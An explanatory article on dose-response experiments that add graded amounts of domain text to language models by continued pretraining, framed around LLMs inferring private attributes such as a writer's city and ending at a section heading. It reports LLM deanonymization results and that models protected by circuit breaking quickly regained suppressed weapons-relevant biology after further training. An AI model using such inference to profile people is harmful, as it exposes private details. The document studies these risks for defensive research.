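# Dose-response experiments: adding graded amounts of domain text to a language model by continued pretraining

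## What is a dose-response experiment with domain text?

A dose-response experiment with domain text measures how a language model's accuracy on one subject changes with the amount of text about that subject in its training. Researchers make several copies of a model that has finished its general training, train each copy further on a different amount of text about, say, beekeeping, and ask every copy the same beekeeping questions. Plotting accuracy against the amount of text gives a curve. The name comes from pharmacology, where the dose is the quantity of a drug and the response is its effect on the patient.

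The experiment is most interesting when it measures an ability that people don't want a model to have. Language models can infer things that people would rather keep private, and it would be useful to know whether leaving a narrow body of text out of a model's training would prevent this. No published experiment appears to vary both the amount of text and the size of the model while scoring such inferences, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the design.

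### Tokens, base models and doses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 models and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

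A base model is a pretrained language model that has had no further training in the experiment. Continued pretraining means training it on more raw text with the same objective, predicting the next token. This training doesn't use worked answers for the model to imitate or rewards for being helpful. Domain text is text about the one subject whose effect the researchers want to measure.

The dose is the amount of domain text researchers add, and it is hard to interpret without its unit. Total tokens include repeats, while unique tokens count each document once, so ten passes over a one-million-token manual make ten million total tokens and one million unique ones. Exposures per fact are the number of times a given fact appears, in any wording. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from the domain text.

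The response is accuracy, the share of questions about the domain that the model answers correctly. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) uses "dose-response" differently. Its dose is a domain's share of the training text, and its response is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The study is unusual in varying both dose and model size, using small models of 51, 124 and 355 million parameters. A larger share went with lower perplexity in all five domains and at all three sizes, although the slope for books was a little more than half the slope for web text. But a model can get better at predicting text about a subject without answering more questions about it correctly.

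### Recalling a fact and inferring from it

Suppose the domain text contains the sentence that honeybees rarely forage when the air is colder than about 10 °C. A recall question has its answer in the text, such as "Below what temperature do honeybees mostly stay in the hive?" An inference question has an answer that the text does not contain, so the model must derive it from facts, clues or both. An example is "A beekeeper logged 6 °C at noon on a still, sunny day. Did the counter at the hive entrance register many bees or hardly any?" To answer, the model needs the fact about temperature and has to apply it to a case that the text never mentions.

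Working out where a writer lives is a similar process. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection on the way to work where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The post names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

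Staab and colleagues tested this on 520 real, public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, which they labelled by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and location. Nine models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. For location, which it had to name in free text, its first guess was right in about 86% of cases. Unlike GPT-4, the human labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web. The team also checked whether the models had memorised the profiles and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

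The results from 2026 are hard to interpret. Staab and colleagues did not release the real profiles, so many later studies use SynthPAI, a set of 300 invented profiles and about 7,800 synthetic comments that Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built as a substitute. On SynthPAI, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, measured 70.6% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 67.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, measured 88.7% for GPT-4o on the same dataset with the direct prompting method of 2023. Much of this 18-point difference is probably because Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted less precise locations if they were correct. This matters when reading an accuracy curve, because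 a change in scoring can shift accuracy as much as a large dose of domain text might.

Newer models infer some personal attributes better than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored stated facts and inferences separately for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Among the inferences, 90% of those about the languages a user speaks or writes received high scores, compared with two thirds of those about current residence and 45% of those about family composition. Attributes are harder still to infer when the clues are scattered over many posts. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 50 synthetic users whose homes, workplaces and routines an observer can mostly establish only by combining posts and images. Their best system reached 0.55 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1.

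That is far from perfect, but it can still do harm. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a model-based agent full internet access and found that it could re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News at high precision. Assistants can also reveal sensitive information about their own users. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, had GPT-6.1-Sol write routine messages for users with a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, under an instruction to protect privacy. None of the messages named the attribute. A second model that saw only the messages was given five of them and three guesses at each. It still identified the attribute in 25.2% of cases, after subtracting the rate at which it did so from messages written without the sensitive records.

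### Two explanations

A model might fail to place the commuter in Melbourne for either of two reasons. It may lack the domain fact because its training data included too little text connecting hook turns with the city. Or it may have the fact but lack the general ability to pick out the telling phrase, retrieve the fact without being prompted, and draw the conclusion. Picking out the phrase is part of the difficulty because relevant text can be sparse. In real Reddit histories, the posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence for a user's age or sex typically made up about 3% of everything the user had written.

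If an inference depends on one fact, the model's chance of reaching the answer through that fact is roughly p × q, where p is the chance that it has learned the fact and q is the chance that it uses the fact once learned. With invented values of p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the model names Melbourne 72% of the time. If withholding text about Australian traffic lowers p to 0.1, the figure drops to 8%, even though the model reasons as well as before.

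A low p is enough to make the product low, but withholding text won't work in every case because some inferences have a p that no one can lower. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss a post whose author mentions buying "karak" and snacks for 28 and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after coming home from school. Karak, a spiced milky tea, points to the Gulf, and a developer could in principle filter out text about Gulf food and prices. Inferring the author's age takes only subtraction and the knowledge that people who come home from school are mostly children, which no filter will remove from a training set.

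If unwanted inferences depend mainly on narrow domain facts, developers can suppress them by leaving out the text that carries those facts, with only a modest loss in the model's other abilities. (This would work less well for a model with a search engine, which can look up the missing facts.) If the inferences depend mainly on general ability applied to common knowledge, leaving out domain text achieves little. Yan and colleagues take the second view. They argue that publishers cannot weaken a model's reasoning without making the model less useful, so users often have to protect themselves by altering their text before posting it. Altering the text gives only limited protection. After Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymiser over the Reddit comments and removed the locations it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right.

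The argument from reasoning is incomplete, though. Yan and colleagues contrast reasoning with memorisation, by which they mean storing data about the person. A model that has never seen the commuter's posts must still have stored something about hook turns. Yukhymenko and colleagues make the safer claim that the models succeed through both reasoning and "vast world knowledge", but they do not say how much each contributes.

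The labellers of the original Reddit data graded each attribute for difficulty from 1 to 5, and they describe level 4 cases as often needing a web search but less reasoning than level 3 cases. GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3 in one of their tests, by 84.2% to 77.9%, which is consistent with a model that has stored a very large number of facts. But the dataset has only 66 labels at level 4, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

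### Why comparing finished models cannot settle it

The obvious approach is to compare how well existing models infer. Yukhymenko and colleagues compared 18 models and found that accuracy rose with model size and general capability. Staab and colleagues had already found the same pattern within the Llama 2 family, where the model with 7 billion parameters scored 51% and the one with 70 billion scored 66%.

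More capable models have usually been trained on more text, including more text about Melbourne, so general ability may not explain their better results. Makhlouf and colleagues compared ten models and found that those with more training tokens generally inferred attributes better. They did not attribute this to the number of tokens, because the models also differed in architecture and training procedure.

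Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text may not hold p constant, because a larger model retains more of that text. Makhlouf and colleagues list the same 2 trillion training tokens for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, for example. Staab and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others in which verbatim memorisation grew with both model size and repetition. If the same is true of facts, the larger model has a higher p as well as any advantage it has in q.

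Comparisons in which the smaller model scores higher also fail to isolate the effect of domain knowledge. On SynthPAI, Yan and colleagues measured 54.5% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 44.6% for Llama 2 with 13 billion. The smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. The extra training may have added domain knowledge, but it surely improved general skills too, and the two models come from different generations.

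### What adding text to one model changes

In a dose-response experiment, all copies of the model start with identical parameters, so they have the same size, architecture, training history and general ability. The researchers then choose how much domain text to train each copy on, much as they would assign doses in a drug trial instead of surveying people who already take the drug. If the copy trained on 100 million tokens of domain text answers more questions correctly than the copy trained on 10 million, the added training caused the improvement, because the copies did not differ in size or earlier training. Further training on any text changes a model, so attributing the improvement to the domain text in particular requires suitable controls, which the researchers can arrange.

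Testing several doses also shows how much domain text is needed to improve the model and whether each added batch helps as much as the last, whereas a single before-and-after comparison can show only that the text helps.

A dose of zero does not mean zero knowledge, because the base model's pretraining data may have included hundreds of mentions of hook turns. The experiment measures only what further text adds. Adding text to a model that lacks it is also not quite the reverse of withholding that text from the start. Finally, showing that the text caused a change does not yet decide between the two explanations, since the shape of a curve may or may not distinguish knowledge from general ability.

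### Three shapes

Researchers usually plot the dose on a logarithmic scale, so each step along the axis multiplies the amount of text by the same factor. The figures for the first two shapes below are invented.

If accuracy climbs smoothly, it might be 40% at 10 million tokens, 45% at 100 million and 50% at 1 billion. This curve is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the dose by a given factor, here ten, always adds the same number of points, here five.

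In a threshold jump, accuracy barely moves below a certain dose, called the threshold, and rises fast above it. On questions with four options, for example, accuracy might be 25%, the level of blind guessing, at both 10 million and 100 million tokens, then reach 70% at 1 billion.

Saturation means that accuracy rises at first and then levels off as more text is added. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) describes a pattern like this for a small model trained on educational text. Average accuracy over a set of standard tests rose from 43.55% to 43.94% with the first 400 million tokens. Between 400 million and 1 billion tokens, scores on knowledge-heavy tests kept rising while others stalled or fell slightly. The paper calls the early improvements substantial, which overstates an average gain of 0.4 points. Some individual scores changed more than the average.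 Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, rose from 38.2% to 41.1%, while the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 5.2%.

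## How is such an experiment built and scored?

### Choosing the domain

Current language models can already answer many questions about honeybees, so researchers look for a domain on which the base model scores near chance. They can invent the facts, which guarantees that the pretraining data didn't contain them, but invented facts lack the many connections to other subjects that real facts have. They can also use obscure real text, or remove a domain from the pretraining data and train a new model from scratch, the option that takes the most compute.

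In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 obscure articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all, from a reading-comprehension dataset called QuALITY. The dataset includes 4,609 four-option questions. To check that the texts were obscure, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the questions with and without the relevant text in the prompt. It answered 86% correctly with the text and 51% without it, and the team concluded from the gap that the corpus was obscure enough.

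This is a loose check, because the base model, Llama 3 8B, scored 39.5% closed-book before any further training, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Part of that gap may come from knowledge of the books and part from good guesses based on the wording of the options. The team also had to add the title and the author's name to each question, because asking what "the author" thinks makes no sense without the article.

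In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed documents about biology with possible uses in weapons. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. A $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs, more than many academic groups could spend on the starting point of an experiment.

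### Drawing the doses and training the copies

Researchers draw the doses from one large pool of domain text and space them by a constant factor, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens. Ideally the samples are nested, so that the 10-million-token sample contains the whole 1-million-token sample. If researchers drew each sample independently, a small one might include the passages that answer the test questions and a larger one might miss them. With nesting, however, an unlucky draw for the smallest sample also affects every larger one. Repeating the experiment with the pool in a different random order shows how much this changes the results.

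The pool's contents also determine what a larger dose adds. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of synthetic text about how the people, places and ideas in each source relate to one another. They drew random subsamples of different sizes without replacement and trained the base model separately on each. Because the whole pool derives from the same 265 texts, a smaller sample mostly means fewer restatements of each fact. If they had instead sampled a tenth of the original texts, the model would have trained on the answers to roughly a tenth of the questions. Recall would then rise with the dose because the training data covered more of the test, even if the model learned each included text equally well at every dose.

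Checkpoints (snapshots of a model's parameters) saved during a single run on the largest dose are a poor substitute for separate runs on the smaller doses, because the learning rate differs. This is the number that sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Under the widely used cosine schedule, it climbs briefly to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve, often to nearly zero at the planned end of training. In a run planned for 100 million tokens, the rate after 10 million is still about 98% of its peak, whereas a run planned for 10 million tokens would have finished by then, with its rate close to zero. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about a checkpoint saved halfway through a run, and *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) cites a 2022 result that a model performs best at a given token count only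 if the schedule has the matching length.

Models usually improve quickly as the learning rate falls, and only the last checkpoint gets the full benefit. Earlier checkpoints therefore understate what a small dose can do, and the schedule alone could make the curve turn upwards at the largest dose. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, avoid this by giving every configuration its own complete run and schedule.

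A compromise that takes less compute is to branch each dose off a single long run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes a run of about 20 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, with short branches at regular intervals in which the rate drops. Each branch performs about as well as a separate cosine run of the same total length. Branching is useful when the doses are close together. When each dose is ten times the last, separate runs for all the smaller doses add only about 11% to the compute of the largest run, so branching saves little.

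Separate runs also need separate learning rates. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, at every model size tested. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of training length, while *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) puts it closer to the cube root. For a dose 100 times larger, the best rate would be about 10 times lower by the first estimate and 5 times lower by the second. These figures come from pretraining, and continued pretraining may follow a different rule. Still, a single rate that suits the middle of the range would probably worsen results at the smallest and largest doses, and worse results at the largest doses would look like saturation.

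Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tried two or three learning rates for each configuration and reported the best accuracy. This is better than using one rate throughout, but choosing the rate by its test score inflates the result a little. Choosing it on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

### Four units of dose

A dose of 100 million tokens can refer to very different experiments. Suppose a beekeeping manual is 1 million tokens long and states each fact once.

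| Training text | Total domain tokens | Unique domain tokens | Exposures per fact | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manual, 100 times over | 100M | 1M | 100 | 100% |
| 100 different rewordings of the manual, once each | 100M | 100M | 100 | 100% |
| 100 manuals with no facts in common, once each | 100M | 100M | 1 | 100% |
| 100 rewordings of the manual among 900M tokens of general text | 100M | 100M | 100 | 10% |

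All four could contain the same number of domain tokens, but they would probably produce different accuracies.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much exact repetition costs. They compared models by loss, which, like perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would bring a model of the same size to the same loss. If four passes over 1 million tokens do as much good as 2.5 million fresh tokens, then η is 1.5/3, and each repeated token is worth half a fresh one.

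In Chai and Xiong's runs, a second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an equal amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. This fits an older result in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), where a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. Heavy repetition can do harm, though. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same amount of unique text, counting only the runs where that comparison was available. Going over one chunk of text several times before moving to the next also gave worse results than spreading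 the repeats out.

The main experiment stopped at 16 passes, so a hundred passes over a manual is far outside the range tested. The study also measures loss on text the model has not trained on. A model memorising the manual could get worse at predicting other beekeeping text while getting better at recall questions about the manual, so the study's exchange rate doesn't carry over directly to accuracy.

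Repetition is especially awkward when an experiment also varies model size. Wang and Kanamori repeated a pool of 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text and found that 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 in a model with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes gave the lower loss, and at 520 million they did so in all twelve paired comparisons. Chai and Xiong likewise repeated a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens and found that the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, report a mild trend in the opposite direction, but they increased the total amount of training text in proportion to model size. An experimenter who raises the dose by repeating a small corpus may therefore mistake a large model's lower tolerance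 of repetition for an effect of size on learning. Raising the dose with newly worded text avoids most of this problem.

No design can vary the dose and hold everything else constant. At a fixed mixing ratio, a larger dose also adds general text and lengthens the run, as in Wang and Kanamori's experiment. At a fixed total length, it raises the mixing ratio, which can itself affect whether a model learns a fact. Li and colleagues fixed the length and varied unique text and repetition separately, which allows some comparisons in which only the number of unique tokens and the amount of repetition differ. For example, domain text takes up 10% of training whether the model sees a set equal to 2.5% of the training budget four times or a set four times larger once. They found that loss was lowest at around five passes for mathematics and at fewer passes for Wikipedia, code and medical text.

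### Controls

If accuracy on beekeeping questions rises by ten points after training on beekeeping text, the model may have learned facts from the text. The rise could also come from the extra training itself, practice at answering questions, or familiarity with how people write about bees. Testing each explanation requires its own comparison.

Training another copy on the same amount of general text shows what further training does by itself. O'Brien and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training several models on Wikipedia articles with the settings they had used for biology text. The filtered models did not improve on the biology questions. But other models had learned the biology and then received a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Their biology scores recovered quickly, although the Wikipedia text was not about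 the suppressed biology. If the team had trained these models only on biology papers, they might have credited the papers with teaching facts the models already knew.

Adding text from another domain tests whether skills transfer. Han and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the QuALITY texts and, in some runs, added an equal amount of question-and-answer text about medical records from the LongHealth dataset. The medical text contained nothing about the QuALITY articles and stories, yet it improved the accuracy curve on them. Questions and answers about the QuALITY texts helped more. Han and colleagues take this to mean that question-and-answer text teaches both facts and a general habit of retrieving them. In the earlier formula p × q, the medical text could raise q, the chance of using a fact, but not p, the chance of having learned it. Their graph's axis includes only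 QuALITY tokens, so at the same point on it, the runs with medical text had about twice as much training in total. Adding an equal amount of ordinary web text instead would show whether the extra training contributed to the improvement.

A third comparison uses text with the domain's vocabulary and document style but with the facts changed, so any improvement can't come from learning the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues produced such text for a different purpose. They hoped that training a filtered model on false biology would make it harder to teach the model real biology later. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two versions, one that changed names and numbers in ways a layperson wouldn't notice and one that replaced most of the content with school-level material about cells.

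Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that biology-style text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place, since the instructions for the subtler version were to preserve common knowledge. Part of the gain from real domain text may therefore not come from the facts in it, and an experiment without this control can't estimate how much.

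Every run should include replay, because a model that has lost the ability to follow a question will score badly however much it has learned about the domain. Han and colleagues set replay at 10%. Replay isn't always enough. Yang and colleagues tuned the amount when they trained on the original 1.3 million tokens, and the model still finished below its starting accuracy. Testing general ability at each dose shows whether training is causing this kind of damage.

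Researchers should train each copy several times with different random seeds, which change the order of the text and other chance elements of training. Wang and Kanamori used three seeds for most of their smaller models and six or seven for each comparison at 520 million parameters. The error bars in Han and colleagues' graphs come from asking one trained model the same questions eight times, so they reflect variation in its answers but not variation between training runs. The limited number of questions also adds noise. With 868 questions and accuracy near 35%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two doses is weak evidence that the dose had an effect.

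### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

O'Brien and colleagues measured what their filter had removed with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% by chance, probably because correct answers often need more qualification than wrong ones. In a dose-response experiment, a model that started choosing the longest answer at some dose would appear to have learned biology.

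They then gave three larger models the four options without the question, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. The team set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving a more robust subset of 868. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the rest.

The remaining 868 questions still contain some clues to their answers. Subtracting the 405 discarded items from each larger model's correct answers implies that these models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remainder without seeing the questions. The strictly filtered model scored 35% when it did see them, so its ten points above chance may reflect little or no knowledge of the subject.

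A cloze test removes the options from the prompt. The experimenter gives the model the question alone, computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Longer answers have lower total probability because they contain more tokens, so the calculation adjusts for length. Questions with answers such as "Both A and C" don't work in this format, and removing 197 unsuitable questions left 1,076. On this subset, the filtered models scored at about chance, and the unfiltered one scored 36%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model from Meta, fell from 72% on the full multiple-choice test to 46% on the cloze subset.

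Researchers who write their own questions can prevent some of this. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They fixed the letter of each correct answer in advance and asked Claude to keep the answers similar in length and, if possible, to avoid making the correct one the longest.

### Scoring that creates jumps

The scoring method can change the shape of a dose-response curve. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the chance of producing each one correctly rises with the dose from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the tenth power of these numbers: 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Per-token accuracy rises by ten points at every step, but the exact-match curve looks flat at first and then rises steeply.

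Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about "emergent abilities", which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted several apparent jumps using continuous measures, which give partial credit, and the curves became smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument.

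Later work has narrowed this claim. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, where the jump remains under a continuous measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

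*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers, each from a different random seed, and scores them by the loss on the worst token of each answer. Although this measure is continuous, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. If outcomes cluster like this and an experimenter trains only one copy per dose, a jump between two doses may only mean that the second copy had a more favorable seed.

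A jump in exact-match accuracy could be an artefact of scoring, a real change in the model, or chance variation between random seeds. Experimenters can check for a scoring artefact by recording the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy, and for chance variation by repeating the run with different seeds. Multiple-choice accuracy needs the same checks, because a model gets no credit until the correct option scores higher than the other three.

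### Practice at the test

A model can also score higher because its training text resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in 2024 that familiarity with a test's format explained much of the difference in scores between models. If a filter removes biology exam questions from the training text, the model loses practice with that kind of question as well as the biology facts they contain.

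O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, after removing those that mentioned the filtered biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust biology questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't explain why the filtered model did worse. The gain was probably small because both models had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and answers. The extra training also raised scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by eight to ten points, and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by two to three.

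The medical question-and-answer text in Han and colleagues' experiment suggests that practice can matter more when the rest of the training text is plain documents. Giving every copy the same practice before testing, or the same worked examples in the prompt, keeps the comparison between doses fair. It is harder to decide whether such practice should count as real learning. If the experiment is about unwanted inferences, a habit of retrieving facts is part of the danger, so an experimenter would want to measure it separately rather than try to eliminate it.

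### An example design

A complete experiment might use 2,000 invented customs spread over 50 invented cities. For example, drivers in Tarnholt might pay the bridge toll with brass tokens. A language model writes 100 million tokens of varied text about these customs, at about 100 tokens per mention, so each custom appears 500 times. The text should state each custom in both directions, from city to custom and from custom to city, because models trained on "A is B" often fail at "B is A", as Yang and colleagues also discuss. Otherwise researchers could mistake this failure for an inability to infer.

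The five doses are nested samples of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million unique tokens. Each sample draws equally on every custom, so even the smallest dose covers the whole test. The doses give 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 exposures per fact, respectively. Every run adds 10% replay. The three base models come from one family, for example Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, which Han and colleagues also trained.

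One control replaces the domain text with the same amount of general text. The other keeps the domain text but assigns each custom to a randomly chosen wrong city. The test should leave that wrong city out of the answer options, because otherwise a model that learned the false text well would score below chance.

Each custom has two questions. The recall question asks in which city drivers pay the toll with brass tokens. The inference question shows a forum post whose author left the brass tokens in another coat and had to turn back before the bridge, and asks where the author lives. The experimenter scores both by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four city names of similar length. Every prompt includes the same worked examples from an unrelated subject. The experimenter also tests every copy, and the three base models without further training, open-book, with the custom stated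 in the prompt. If a model still can't identify the author's city, more domain text is unlikely to help.

Five doses, three model sizes and three kinds of text (the domain text and two controls) make 45 conditions. Running each condition with three seeds takes 135 training runs. Trying three learning rates on the domain text at every dose and size takes another 45, for a total of 180. The choice between learning rates is based on 400 of the 2,000 question pairs, set aside for this purpose, and the controls use the rates chosen for the domain text.

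Most of these runs are small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, all 180 together need about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than twice what Han and colleagues estimate for generating the text for their largest single run and training on it. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, would take about five days to do the training, not counting the time to write the text and run the tests.

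## When does accuracy rise smoothly, level off or fall?

Yang and colleagues found a long, smooth rise in accuracy in their QuALITY experiment and built a mathematical model to explain it. The curve's shape depends heavily on EntiGraph, their method for writing the synthetic text.

### The EntiGraph curve

EntiGraph works in two steps. GPT-4 first lists an article's entities, which are the important people, places, objects and ideas in it. Then, given the article and two of these entities, it retells the content twice, stressing a different entity each time, and discusses how the two interact. Yang and colleagues ran the second step on every pair of entities in each article and on some groups of three. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs, which helps explain why the synthetic corpus ended up about 350 times as long as its source.

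The team trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over this corpus's 455 million unique domain tokens (910 million in total), and closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Runs on smaller samples showed that accuracy rose almost log-linearly with the number of unique tokens. The team's fitted formula gives about 43% at 1 million unique tokens, 48% at 10 million and 52% at 100 million, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase.

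The synthetic text may have passed on information about the books from GPT-4's own training, but that can't fully explain Llama's score, because Llama ended up with a higher closed-book score than GPT-4. GPT-4 also had each article in its prompt while writing the text, and it answers far more questions correctly with the article than without it. Some of the conclusions it can draw from the stories probably ended up in the synthetic text as plain statements.

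Training on the original articles alone lowered accuracy, and a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the drop. The team's best setting was four passes with 10% replay, or about 5 million domain tokens. By the fitted formula, 5 million unique EntiGraph tokens already raise accuracy to about 46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on a narrow set of articles may damage the model's general command of English, and that the articles express each fact in too few ways for the model to learn it well. Open-book tests could help separate these explanations, because damaged English would lower accuracy even with the article in the prompt.

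Rewording the articles did not raise accuracy as much as EntiGraph either. The team had a language model rewrite each article many times at three levels of difficulty. They stopped at 38 million tokens, when accuracy was clearly below the EntiGraph curve and rising more slowly. A rewording mostly repeats the connections the article's author made, whereas writing about a chosen pair of entities may require the model to spell out a connection the author left implicit.

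Question-and-answer text raised accuracy very steeply, but the team stopped at 28 million tokens because generating it had already cost more than $5,000.

### Facts as links in a graph

Yang and colleagues propose an explanation for why 455 million tokens of synthetic text help even though they add no new information to the original 1.3 million. In their account, a language model memorises the connections stated in a text but mostly fails to infer the implied ones, and synthetic text helps by stating these explicitly. Their mathematical model represents each entity as a point and each connection as an arrow from one point to another.

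Suppose a story includes the facts that Nell keeps the lighthouse, the lighthouse marks the reef, and the reef hides a wreck. The four entities form 12 ordered pairs, with Nell–lighthouse and lighthouse–Nell counted separately. The story directly connects 3 pairs. Another 3 follow from combining these connections: Nell–reef, Nell–wreck and lighthouse–wreck. The other 6 pairs reverse the first 6, and the model cannot derive them.

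The generator now repeatedly draws one of the 12 ordered pairs at random and looks for a chain of arrows from the starting entity to the target. If no chain exists, it writes nothing. Otherwise, it writes a text that connects the starting entity to every entity along the chain, and the language model memorises these connections. For example, a text about Nell and the wreck connects Nell to the lighthouse, the reef and the wreck.

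Some connections therefore come up more often than others. The generator adds Nell–reef when it draws either Nell and the reef or Nell and the wreck, so the chance is 2 in 12 per draw. For Nell–wreck and lighthouse–wreck, the chance is only 1 in 12 each. The chance that Nell–reef is still missing after t draws is (10/12)ᵗ. After 12 draws, there is an 89% chance that the language model has learned this connection, and a 65% chance for each of the other two. On average, it has learned 43% of all the pairs by that point.

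The general formula is

Acc(t) = p + C (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where t is the number of draws, which stands for the dose. The source text states a share p of all possible connections (this p is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula p × q), and C is the share that one can derive by chaining. The term aₖ is the chance that a single draw adds a connection of type k, and μ(k) is the share of the derivable connections that belong to that type. In the lighthouse story, both p and C are 3/12. One third of the derivable connections have a chance of 2/12 per draw, and two thirds have a chance of 1/12.

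As t grows, every term (1 − aₖ)ᵗ shrinks towards zero, and accuracy approaches p + C, which is 50% for the lighthouse story. Further text cannot raise this limit because the source lacks some chains of arrows, such as one from the wreck to Nell.

The ceiling C depends on how densely the source connects its entities. For a large random graph with an average of λ arrows leaving each entity, Yang and colleagues show that C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the chance that the chains starting from an entity soon die out, given by the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ−1)). The term is squared because the starting entity must lead to many others and many others must lead to the target. C is about 88% with three arrows per entity but about 34% with 1.5, so two corpora of the same length can have very different ceilings.

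In this account, GPT-4 makes all the inferences and Llama only memorises them. A QuALITY question that requires an inference from the original article becomes a recall question once a synthetic text states the answer. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that Llama became better at inference.

### Three stages of growth

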